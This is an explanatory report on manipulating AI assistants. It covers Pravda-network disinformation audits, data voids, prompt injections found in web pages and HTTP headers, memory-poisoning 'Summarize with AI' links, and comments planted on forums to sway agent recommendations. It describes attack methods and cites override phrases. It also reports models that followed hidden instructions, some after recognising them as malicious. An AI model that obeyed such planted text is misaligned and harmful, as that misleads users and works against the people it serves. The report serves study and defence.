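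In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. The report was widely cited. In October Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put the figure at 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published by the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*.

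| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in March 2025 | Questions asked on April 22, 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Material | 15 false claims that the network had spread | 13 questions, 5 of them based on NewsGuard's claims |
| Wording | For each claim, one neutral prompt, one that assumed it was true and one meant to elicit misinformation | Neutral questions that asked for a yes or no |
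| Counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 151 of 450 answers (34%) | 21 of 416 (5%) |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two audits differ much less on how often Pravda pages appeared than on how often chatbots endorsed the claims, so most of the gap in endorsement rates probably comes from the questions and the scoring. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were loaded, and some of those meant to elicit misinformation included instructions for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard did not break down its results by type of prompt. In principle, nearly all of the 151 failures could have come from the 300 loaded prompts, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what someone who asks a neutral question will read.

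One claim appears in both audits with different wording. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban, which never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it.

Wording does not explain everything, however. NewsGuard also asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Four of ten chatbots said yes, citing Pravda articles about a staged video, one of them dated February 20, about two weeks before NewsGuard published. Alyukov and colleagues asked the same question two months later, by which time fact-checkers had probably caught up. In an informal test in November, the University of Technology Sydney put both claims to ChatGPT and Copilot, which called them false and linked to fact-checks (UTS, 2025). If timing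 explains the difference, planted stories are most dangerous in their first weeks.

### Grooming or a gap in the news

Alyukov and colleagues blamed data voids for the links to Pravda sites. None of the 96 answers to their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, contained such a link. The links appeared in 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and in 20 of 160 answers to five very specific questions modelled on Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with links, Grok gave six, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. But Gemini confirmed false claims most often, accounting for about 14 of the 21 failures, so most failures occurred in answers that did not link to a Pravda site.

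Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. But a third of the other 30 presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", so a reader could easily think the matter was unsettled.

The researchers argued that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. That is fair evidence about intent, but a network that republishes everything in dozens of languages will fill many voids even if nobody planned it. The remedy depends partly on the cause. If voids are the main problem, paying for reliable reporting on neglected subjects would help, even where nobody is attacking. Alyukov and colleagues also warned that exaggerating Russia's reach helps its propagandists justify their budgets. They were cautious about their results because they had tested only four chatbots with 13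 prompts.

The audits provide little evidence about training, because chatbots that link to Pravda articles have found them through search. Researchers would need to ask the same questions with search turned off to learn whether the network had also shaped the models themselves. The network could still enter training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles, which developers use for training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the language model's developers removed the network's sites from their Russian training data as a precaution.

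In 2026, members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI systems deliberately published false stories saying that Trump had died of rabies after J.D. Vance infected him. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the story. Trump is widely covered, but a claim this odd, like the BBC reporter's hot-dog ranking, creates its own data void because no reliable source has had a reason to deny it.

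### Asking again in 2026

Audits in 2026 found rates from 7% to about 70%, and much of the spread again comes from differences in the questions asked. At the low end, Centrum.cz reports that chatbots named the Pravda network as a source in response to two of 30 queries from the German broadcaster NDR.

The British think tank Demos studied a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the EU and the United States have sanctioned. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that Demos asked five companies' models questions based on 50 of the operation's narratives, in English, French and German. In 16.6% of 3,000 answers, the models used the foundation's material in a way that could help spread it. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without disclosing that the information came from a sanctioned source, and in 52% they rejected the claims. OpenAI replied that the model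 Demos had tested was available only to developers and was no longer in use. A critic at the blog flyingpenguin objected that Demos had asked leading questions and had not shown that Russia built the sites to influence AI.

The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that rates the risk of disinformation on news sites. For GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34%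 of all their answers. Mistral's answers also varied when researchers asked it eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, from a flat yes to a statement that no evidence existed.

The questions were chosen because they lacked good sources, so these rates measure how bad the answers get in that situation, not how often users encounter it. Even so, the rates are high for models in use in 2026.

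GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the answers agreed with the claim about as often as before. The sample was too small to detect a modest difference, but a lack of effect would make sense if the same claims are available elsewhere. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, used trained coders to check whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the documents that did, because mainstream sites also carried such material.

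Audits use questions that researchers chose, while web traffic gives some idea of what real users do. 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin Russian sites between October and December 2025. Claude accounted for almost 10% of referrals to one of the Pravda sites. Chatbots sent only a tiny fraction of the visits to RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Traffic data doesn't show what the chatbots said about the sites, and some users may have asked for these sources by name.

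### How much of the web do machines write?

Language models also let people with no political aim fill the web with text far more cheaply than the content farms of 2010 did. NewsGuard had counted more than 3,000 AI-generated news sites by March 2026, according to Sadeghi, who led its Pravda audit. That count does not measure the share of new pages that are machine-written, and any estimate of that share depends on software that guesses whether a machine wrote a text.

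Graphite, a marketing firm, published one of the most cited estimates in 2025. It ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. The detector classed about half of the new articles as mostly machine-written from late 2024 on, and the share had stopped rising. On articles from before ChatGPT's release, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2%. It missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with one of OpenAI's models. If $m$ is the measured share, $f_p$ the false positive rate and $f_n$ the share of machine-written articles it misses, the true share is

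$$s = \frac{m - f_p}{1 - f_p - f_n} = \frac{0.50 - 0.042}{1 - 0.042 - 0.006} \approx 0.48$$

So the known errors hardly change the result. However, Graphite measured how often the detector missed machine-written text using only unedited output from a single model. Edited text and text from other models probably escape detection more often, which would make the true share higher. The result depends even more on what counts as machine-written. Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, reported in 2025 that about 74% of new pages contained some machine-written text but only 2.5% were entirely machine-written.

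Readers see much less of this text than its volume suggests. Graphite found that people wrote about 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's results. Assistants that rely on search engines should benefit from the same filtering, except in data voids.

### Training on machine-written text

Machine-written pages also enter the training data of later models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when each generation trains only on the output of the one before, an effect they called model collapse. Each model slightly underproduces rare words and facts, so the next model's training data contains even fewer of them, and the errors build up. In one test, a passage about medieval architecture turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails by the ninth generation.

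Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. Their models did not collapse. A simpler problem shows why. Suppose the "model" is only an estimate of the average height in a town, based on a sample of 1,000 people, and the squared error of such an estimate is $\sigma^2$ on average. The model then invents 1,000 heights around its estimate, and the next model learns from those. If each new batch replaces the old data, every generation adds a full new error. If the old data stays, the batch for generation $t$ is only $1/t$ of the pool, so its error counts for $1/t$ as much, and its square for $1/t^2$:

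$$E_{\text{replace}} = t\,\sigma^2 \qquad E_{\text{keep}} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < 1.65\,\sigma^2$$

After ten generations the error is $10\sigma^2$ if each generation's data replaces the earlier data, and about $1.55\sigma^2$ if it is added to the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for linear regression, a basic statistical method, and saw the same pattern in small language models.

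Developers keep older copies of the web, so their situation is closer to the second case. But the calculation assumes that every batch is the same size, and the limit may not hold if machine-written text grows much faster than that. Released models have kept improving while the machine-written share of the web has risen, which is evidence against any general collapse so far. It is weaker evidence that models have retained rare facts, since a model could lose some of those while its average scores still rose.

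## Hidden instructions on web pages and in assistant memory, 2025 to 2026

An injected instruction can work without a data void, unlike a planted article, but only if the model follows it. Experiments from 2022 to 2024 mostly tested instructions that researchers had written themselves. In 2026, several teams searched the web for instructions that others had published, to find out how common they are, who writes them and whether models follow them.

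### Searching for known phrases

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these searches for their paper *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24,834,442 hosts, where a host is the part of an address that names the server, such as www.example.com.

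Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for phrases. They collected typical ones from earlier research and security reports, such as the order to ignore all previous instructions, and swapped in other verbs and nouns, which gave them 3,963 phrases. Their program searched each page for all of them in a single pass.

Tutorials and news stories about prompt injection quote the same phrases that injections use, so a matching phrase does not prove that a page contains one. The researchers grouped matches that had the same wording, surroundings and position on the page, and two reviewers labelled the groups. They opened typical pages in a browser and checked each unresolved case to see whether the text gave a model an order or only discussed one. They judged 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl to be real injections. Of the 999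 hosts with a match, only 285 had a real injection. The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header, one of the lines that a server sends ahead of a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there.

They also queried Censys and Shodan, which scan internet addresses directly and so find servers that no page links to. This added 3,312 injections on another 1,757 hosts, for a total of 15,387 on 2,042 hosts.

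### One host in 87,000

Only the Common Crawl part can show how common injections are. The researchers asked Censys and Shodan only for servers whose responses matched a phrase, so nobody knows how many servers without one those services had scanned. Dividing the 24.8 million hosts by all 2,042 would give one in 12,000, which is far too high a rate, because most of the 2,042 did not come from the crawl. The right calculation is

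$$\frac{24{,}834{,}442 \text{ hosts searched}}{285 \text{ hosts with an injection}} \approx 87{,}000$$

or about one host in 87,000. By pages, the rate is about one in 124,000.

This is a lower bound because the method could miss injections. The phrase list covers explicit orders in English, so it misses other languages, disguised text, instructions inside images and unusual wording. Nestaas and colleagues had steered Bing by greeting it by name and praising a product, which probably matches nothing on the list. Common Crawl also lacks pages behind a login and most social media. A site can also send an instruction only to AI agents, a form of the cloaking that web spammers used. Khodayari and colleagues do not estimate how much they missed.

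The rate of injections also varied with a site's popularity. They were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than elsewhere and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth, so an assistant that reads only the top search results should encounter fewer of them. But job listing, shopping and web hosting sites had raised rates even when they were fairly popular.

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections that the researchers found in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that businesses or individuals had posted on someone else's platform, such as job advertisements, and these were on just 25 hosts. The remaining 220 injections, or 1.8%, came from users writing in places such as comment sections. A spammer without a well-ranked site would have to use this last route, which was the least common on the pages that Common Crawl covers.

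### What the writers wanted

The researchers reduced the 15,387 injections to 363 templates by ignoring small differences, such as whether the model should tell a story about a tiger or a unicorn. Of these, 54 covered 95% of the injections. The most common, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

This repetition means that there are fewer independent writers than hosts. One template, an instruction to return a fixed piece of text forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the total, almost always once on each. A header called X-LLM appeared on 1,017 hosts. The counts are so close that these machines probably share one server configuration. A filter that recognised the 54 templates would stop nearly everything in this collection, but writers could easily reword them.

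The researchers then sorted the injections by aim. An injection could have more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers, or repeat one word millions of times |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this text or collect these personal details |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a given phrase in the job application |
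| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something arbitrary |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend this product, cite this page or rate this candidate highest |
| Theft of information | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as an offensive aim, but many disruptive injections look like protests against scrapers, programs that copy sites in bulk. The disruption and protection rows list 3,659 hosts in total, but the whole collection has only 2,042, so at least 1,617 hosts appear in both. One injection contains an order for the model to return random numbers, followed by a notice that anyone who trains on the site gives up their intellectual property.

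Hidden instructions can also help detect bots, including ones that may be sending spam. An employer might hide a line asking any AI to begin its application with "I AM A BOT" in order to spot automated applicants. Some sites use a more elaborate test, telling the model to request a particular page and include its own name and the answer to a sum, which reveals that the visitor is a program.

Promotion, the aim closest to spam, accounts for about a tenth of the injections. More than a third of those came from one site, which repeated an order on 540 pages to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and to trust no other. Even if all 139 hosts with promotional injections had been in the Common Crawl sample, they would make up about one host in 179,000. Demands for a positive review appeared on 85 hosts, and attempts to promote a job candidate on 23.

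People also write such instructions in documents that web crawlers would never reach. According to Search Engine Journal, a man suing a bariatric surgery practice in Connecticut filed a motion in July 2026 with a message scattered through it in white three-point type. The message asked any AI model that processed the filing to agree with the filing.

### Where the instructions hide

About 87% of the injections were invisible to people. Most of these were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, code comments and the structured data that sites provide for search engines. Others used old web spam methods, including text in the background colour and letters one pixel high. In January 2026, the researchers loaded the pages that had injections in ordinary page elements and could see only 5.1% of those injections on screen.

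They also checked old copies of the pages in the Internet Archive to see how long the instructions had been there. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already had an injection. The share was 77% for copies from six months earlier and 66% for copies from twelve months earlier. These figures overstate how long injections last, because the researchers started from pages that still had one in October 2025 and missed pages whose owners had removed it earlier. By January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone, often because an advertisement had expired or a form had changed.

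### Google's scan

In April 2026 Google published its own scan of Common Crawl, which covered several monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Google also began by searching for typical phrases. Its Gemini model then judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

Google sorted the hidden instructions it found by intent. Many were pranks, such as instructions to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, such as a reminder to check the facts. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors, and one long promotional instruction looked like the output of an automated SEO program. Other owners tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that streams endless text.

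A small number of the hidden instructions were written to obtain private data, and some were meant to make the agent delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to succeed, and found no significant number of advanced attacks of the kind researchers had published in 2025. It concluded that most of the instructions came from individual site owners who were experimenting or playing pranks. Khodayari and colleagues reported broadly similar results, finding a lot of disruption but very little theft.

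Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the number of cases could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Snapshots also differ in size, and Google did not say whether it had corrected for that. At that pace the category would triple in a year, but three months are too short to establish a trend. Google expected attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated, because AI systems can now do more for an attacker and attackers can use agents to automate their work.

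The security company Forcepoint published a report in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) says Forcepoint found the same templates on several unrelated domains, including some that tried to make agents send payments, and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a coordinated campaign.

Both scans used Common Crawl, so they miss any pages the archive lacks. Google plans a separate study of social media. Neither scan covered email, shared documents or résumés, which assistants also read. The scans also didn't count false claims that contain no instructions, such as those in the articles about the Apollo-9 wristband.

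### Instructions in HTTP headers

More than half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were in HTTP headers. Headers normally give the browser technical information, such as a file's type or how long to keep a copy, but anyone who runs a server can also create a new header containing any text. Visitors never see this text, but some tools that agents use to fetch pages pass headers to the model.

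In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) checked 217,097,223 HTTP responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot, for headers written for AI systems. The study, done for Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for AI agents, found such headers on 7,959 sites. Of these, 7,271 only pointed agents to another resource, usually a file called llms.txt in which a site describes its content for language models. Thirty sites attempted an injection, 22 of them as pranks. A later scan by the company of llms.txt files on 113,457 sites found two injection attempts.

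Her results and those of Khodayari and colleagues differ less than they seem to. Khodayari and colleagues found header injections on 1,640 hosts, but most of those hosts came from Censys and Shodan, which find machines that ordinary crawls miss. They also counted each injection, so one site that sends the same header with every page can add thousands to the total.

One of the less harmless headers was part of AgentPwn, a research project that lures agents into revealing how they behave. According to ilSoftware.it, the header was disguised as part of a security check and contained instructions for the agent to download and run a scanning program to fix problems in the agent's configuration. The program was genuine and only reported what it found, but a criminal could use the same approach to get an agent to run malicious code.

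Headers also make cloaking easier. Andrews found 139 sites whose responses recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. A server that can make that distinction can also send instructions only to agents. Signals Corps built a test server that sent only agents a header telling them to download and run a script. The page was the same for everyone, so a researcher who checked it in an ordinary browser would have found nothing wrong.

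Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, the models noticed the instructions in her test headers and did not act on them. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs are too few to estimate the exact rate, but the contrast suggests that a careless request can override a model's training to distrust outside text. Such requests are probably not rare, since software instructions often include phrases like "follow the steps on this page".

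### Whether models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also measured the compliance rate, the share of trials in which a model obeys an injected instruction. They randomly selected 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each one. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the injection.

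| Format | What the model receives | Compliance | Trials with no usable answer | Compliance in the remaining trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, without any page code | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | An outline of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | The full page code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | The page code and the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

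Models often failed on the two longest formats because many pages were too long for them to process. The last column therefore excludes failed trials. Plain text still has the worst rate, about three times that of HTML.

According to the researchers, page code shows the model where an instruction sits, so a sentence inside a comment or in letters one pixel high looks suspicious. Once a program has stripped out the code, the same sentence looks like part of the article. Developers often strip the code because shorter text costs less to process, but this makes the system somewhat less safe. The plain-text rate may be too low, since a program that extracts only the words would normally drop headers and comments too, and some trials might have contained no instruction to obey.

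Small models obeyed the injected instructions most often, in 8.0% of plain-text trials, though that figure comes from only three models and 300 trials. The other groups obeyed in 2.4% to 3.4% of plain-text trials. On formats that keep the page's structure, medium-sized and commercial models hardly ever obeyed. The only commercial models tested were GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. Commercial models also pointed out the injection most often, in 25.1% of trials. In six trials, a model recognised the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

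These rates are far below those of the earlier experiments. Pfrommer and colleagues moved products most of the way up GPT-4 Turbo's rankings, but they refined their instructions through repeated testing. Most instructions in the 2026 collection are fixed strings that whoever wrote them may never have tested, and many ask for something conspicuous, such as random numbers in place of a summary. An instruction that only asks the model to mention a product might work more often. The test also covered only summaries, so it doesn't show whether an agent would follow an instruction to delete a file or send money.

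Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a small test of twelve consumer assistants in June 2026. The testers invented a pair of earbuds and published a separate review page for each assistant. On each page, they placed text off the screen with instructions to call the earbuds the best available and end the answer with a code unique to that page. They pasted the link into each assistant, asked whether they should know anything before buying, and checked their server's records to see which assistants had read the page.

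Nine assistants had read the page, and only Mistral followed its instructions, adding both the praise and the code to a summary that mentioned battery problems. Claude, Grok and Kimi told the user that the page was trying to manipulate them. The testers ran nearly every assistant only once, so one in nine is compatible with a true compliance rate anywhere from under 1% to almost 50%.

Even so, the warnings matter to a seller. Suppose a seller gains $G$ when an assistant obeys and loses $L$ when an assistant warns the customer. At these rates the attack pays only if

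$$\tfrac{1}{9}G > \tfrac{3}{9}L$$

so the gain would have to be more than three times the loss. A company with a reputation to protect would probably not take that bet, although a fraudster with a disposable website might.

The same page included a visible claim, worded like an ordinary review and given without evidence, that the battery stopped holding a charge after about three months. All eight assistants that answered from the page repeated the claim, four as fact and four with a warning that nobody had verified it. The claim affected more answers than the hidden instruction, which only one assistant followed.

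### Buttons that write to memory

Many websites now offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which links to an AI assistant and can include a prompt. Clicking the button opens the assistant with the prompt already in its input box, and in the cases below the assistant ran it immediately. Website owners write the prompt, so after the request for a summary they can add a request to remember their company as a trusted source. If the assistant has a memory and complies, it saves this as a note.

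In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant promotional content in the memory of AI assistants, a practice it called AI Recommendation Poisoning. Its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All 31 were real businesses, including health and financial services and one security vendor. Most asked the assistant to remember them as an authority or to cite them in future. The most aggressive prompts put whole passages of marketing copy into the memory, with lists of product features.

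Developers can mark fetched pages, like those in the Common Crawl scans, as outside text. The text in the link instead arrives in the input box, where users type their own requests, so the model is likely to treat it as one of them. The user has agreed only to a summary, unlike readers who knowingly add a newsletter's sender to their address book, as newsletters have long asked them to do.

The scans probably also missed most such links, because Microsoft's examples are polite requests to summarise a page and remember its publisher, and do not tell the model to ignore earlier instructions. Microsoft's count is also incomplete, because it covers only links in email and not buttons on websites.

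Microsoft traced the prompts to ready-made tools. CiteMET, a free software package, provides the code for such buttons, and some website plugins do the same. Their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" that helps a site build a presence in AI memory. A company with a website can therefore try this at almost no cost, and under the break-even condition even a very low success rate could make it worthwhile. Microsoft did not name the companies, so its report did not damage their reputations either.

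It also did not measure how often the prompts worked. Microsoft counted prompts and the companies behind them, but a company gains only if several further things happen. For each person who sees the button, the average number of later answers that change is

$$A = c \times w \times n \times d$$

where $c$ is the probability that the person clicks, $w$ is the probability that the assistant stores the note, $n$ is the number of relevant questions the person asks before the note disappears, and $d$ is how much the note raises the probability of a recommendation. Suppose that one person in 100 clicks, one assistant in ten stores the note, the person later asks five relevant questions, and the note raises the probability by 0.2. Then $A$ is 0.001, or one changed answer for every 1,000 people. These numbers are invented, and no published measurement from the 31 companies' prompts supplies real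 ones. The formula does show the appeal of memory to a seller, since an instruction on a page affects one answer while a note can affect all $n$.

Microsoft said that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier, which suggests that developers had closed some of the gaps. Microsoft's protections for Copilot include filtering known injection patterns and separating users' instructions from outside content. Separation helps less against a link that fills the user's input box.

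Microsoft also described two other ways to get content into an assistant's memory. In one, the assistant reads text that causes it to save that text to memory, which Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated with a mock assistant in 2023. In the other, an attacker persuades people to paste in a prompt that contains a memory request. Microsoft also warned that an assistant that has stored a site as authoritative might extend that trust to the site's comment section, where anyone can write, but it reported no case of this happening.

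Users can usually see and delete what an assistant remembers, but someone who clicked a button weeks ago has little reason to check. Even if they did, they could easily mistake a note that a financial blog is a reliable source for a preference of their own.

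## Planted recommendations in AI answers, 2025 to 2026

In the test with the invented earbuds, far more assistants repeated the page's unsupported claim about the battery than followed its hidden instruction. Like the battery claim, planted recommendations praise a product or assert something false, and the model repeats this as its own finding. Getting the text to the model is harder for the attacker than getting the model to repeat it.

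### Why different questions lead to the same pages

An attacker who wants to influence answers about cancelling a broadband contract can't know how people will word their questions or which searches an agent will run. Zhang and colleagues, the Cornell Tech team that invented the restaurant Sol Azteca, found that the attacker doesn't need to know. They sorted their 176 questions into 11 topics and calculated a recurrence score for each page $u$:

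$$\rho(u) = \frac{\text{questions on the topic for which the agent retrieved } u}{\text{all questions on the topic}}$$

OmniThink fetched one YouTube video for every product-comparison question, so that video scores 1. Few pages come near that score, but many were retrieved for at least two questions on the same topic. Counting only pages where the public can add text, STORM retrieved 163 such repeats, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40.

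An agent words its searches differently each time, but on a narrow subject the search engine has few good pages to choose from, so it ranks the same ones highly anyway. STORM found 48 recurring pages about cancelling Comcast, an American broadband company, probably because companies have little reason to explain how to cancel and customers explain it to each other on forums. It found only one on weight-loss supplements, where the researchers suspect that health authorities and similar sites filled most of the results.

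STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of these pages, so a comment on one of them could reach users of both. But both ran on the same Google-based search service, and products with different search engines would probably share fewer pages. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, the researchers could see only which pages the reports cited. Gemini cited 102 public pages for two or more questions on a topic, and one video about cancelling Comcast's service appeared in 19 reports.

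### Planting a comment in a simulation

The attacker first searches for a topic in many wordings and notes which editable pages keep coming up. The attacker then writes a short passage that promotes a product, matches the tone of the chosen page and fits any question on the topic, and posts it as a wiki edit or forum comment.

As with Sol Azteca, Zhang and colleagues tested this by altering search results on their own machines. Whenever a search returned the chosen page, a program added the planted text to the end of what the agent received. If no search returned the page, the agent saw only genuine results. A language model wrote the planted text for a fictitious product on each topic, then cut it to about 13 words, short enough for a search extract.

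For each run the researchers recorded whether the planted text reached the agent ($E$), whether the report cited the page, and whether it named the product ($M$). No report named the product unless the text had reached the agent, so

$$P(M) = P(E) \times P(M \mid E)$$

These two factors are $r$ and $m$ in the earlier formula for AI search. Most previous experiments set $r$ to 1, but here the researchers measured both. The table shows the results when they altered one page per topic.

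| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted text reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| The report named the product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The report named the product, counting only runs in which the text reached the agent | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The planted page came up in 76.2% of STORM's runs, and 48.6% of the reports from those runs named the nonexistent product, so about 37% of all reports did. The paper's abstract says 38% to 51% of reports cite the planted text, but those figures are from the table's bottom row, which measures mentions rather than citations and counts only runs in which the page came up.

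Altering three pages per topic raised the share of all reports naming the product to between 33% and 46%. The researchers repeated the test with complete Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of threads that were typically 1,000 words long. In that test, the planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents read, but 18% to 31% of the reports still named the product.

Results also varied by topic: once the text had reached the agents, their reports named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. The researchers guess that a new breakdown service fits easily into a discussion of alternatives to the largest provider, while the model treats an unknown cryptocurrency as suspect.

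A real attack could do better than this, because the planted text came last on the page, where agents are most likely to cut it off. It could also do worse. The researchers chose the page that had come up most often in the agents' earlier runs, which an outsider could only estimate by running searches. They also put the text straight into the extract, whereas a search engine decides which sentences of a page to show. Moderators might delete a real comment. And all three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that may be easier to persuade than current ones.

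Companies were already planting posts in Reddit forums about supplements, so Zhang and colleagues ran a further test with 460 questions adapted from such forums, mostly about substances with little evidence behind them. They planted praise for a compound that doesn't exist. The text reached Co-STORM in 99 runs, and 46 reports (10% of the total) named the compound. That is 46% of the runs the text reached, close to the 51% in the earlier test. The overall rate was lower than in that test because these questions varied more, so the same page came up less often.

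### Three defences against planted comments

The researchers first blocked eight large platforms for public content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's searches so that comments there couldn't influence it. Co-STORM ran no extra searches to make up for the loss and used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. A language model graded the reports 4.26 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 4.30 before the block.

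Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking lowers quality, but the loss of 0.04 points is very small. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, not the first-hand experience that forums supply. That is plausible, though they didn't measure what a reader would miss. In the same study, OpenAI's research agent cited almost no public pages, so at least one commercial product already relies very little on them. Blocking a fixed list of platforms would still miss small forums and hacked sites.

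The researchers next tried to detect planted text before the agent used it. Filters against gibberish look for high perplexity and would probably catch the nonsense string that promoted the ColdBrew Master. But the planted comments had lower perplexity than genuine ones, because a language model had written them and people on forums write less predictably. Such a filter would therefore be more likely to remove genuine comments than planted ones. Given one planted and one genuine comment, a filter that flagged low perplexity instead would identify the planted one only about two times in three, compared with one in two by guessing.

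The researchers also considered having a language model check each extract. They calculated that this would increase model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only public platforms and by 33% to 61% if it covered every source, but they didn't test how well it would work. Their finding that screening fails therefore applies only to perplexity and closely related measures.

The third defence examined the finished report. An altered report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to each other, because the attack changed only a sentence or two. The test was weak because the clean reports answered different questions, so some difference between them was natural. The defence was also weak, because nobody outside a laboratory has a clean copy for comparison.

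### What persuades a model to recommend a product

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of presenting the same false recommendation. They gave 13 models 44 requests for a product or service, split evenly among health, finance, law and consumer technology. A program replaced one or three of the top ten Google search results with planted ones and left the rest unchanged. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer recommended the attacker's brand.

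| What the attacker plants | Average success over 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| An order to the agent, hidden in the page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A claim worded as evidence, hidden in the same places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A claim in the search extract that the page itself doesn't contain | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page that poses as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem independent and agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
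| A page posing as an institution, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden instructions rarely worked, which is consistent with the low compliance rates for instructions that researchers found on real pages. Gemini 3 Flash, the model most susceptible to hidden text, recommended the product eight times as often when the text made a claim as when it gave an instruction.

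The number of apparent sources mattered most. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product in 39% of cases with one planted page, 55% with two different pages and 77% with three. Repeating the same page or changing its position among the ten results made no difference. This may be why the operator who promoted the Apollo-9 wristband published expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials instead of repeating one article.

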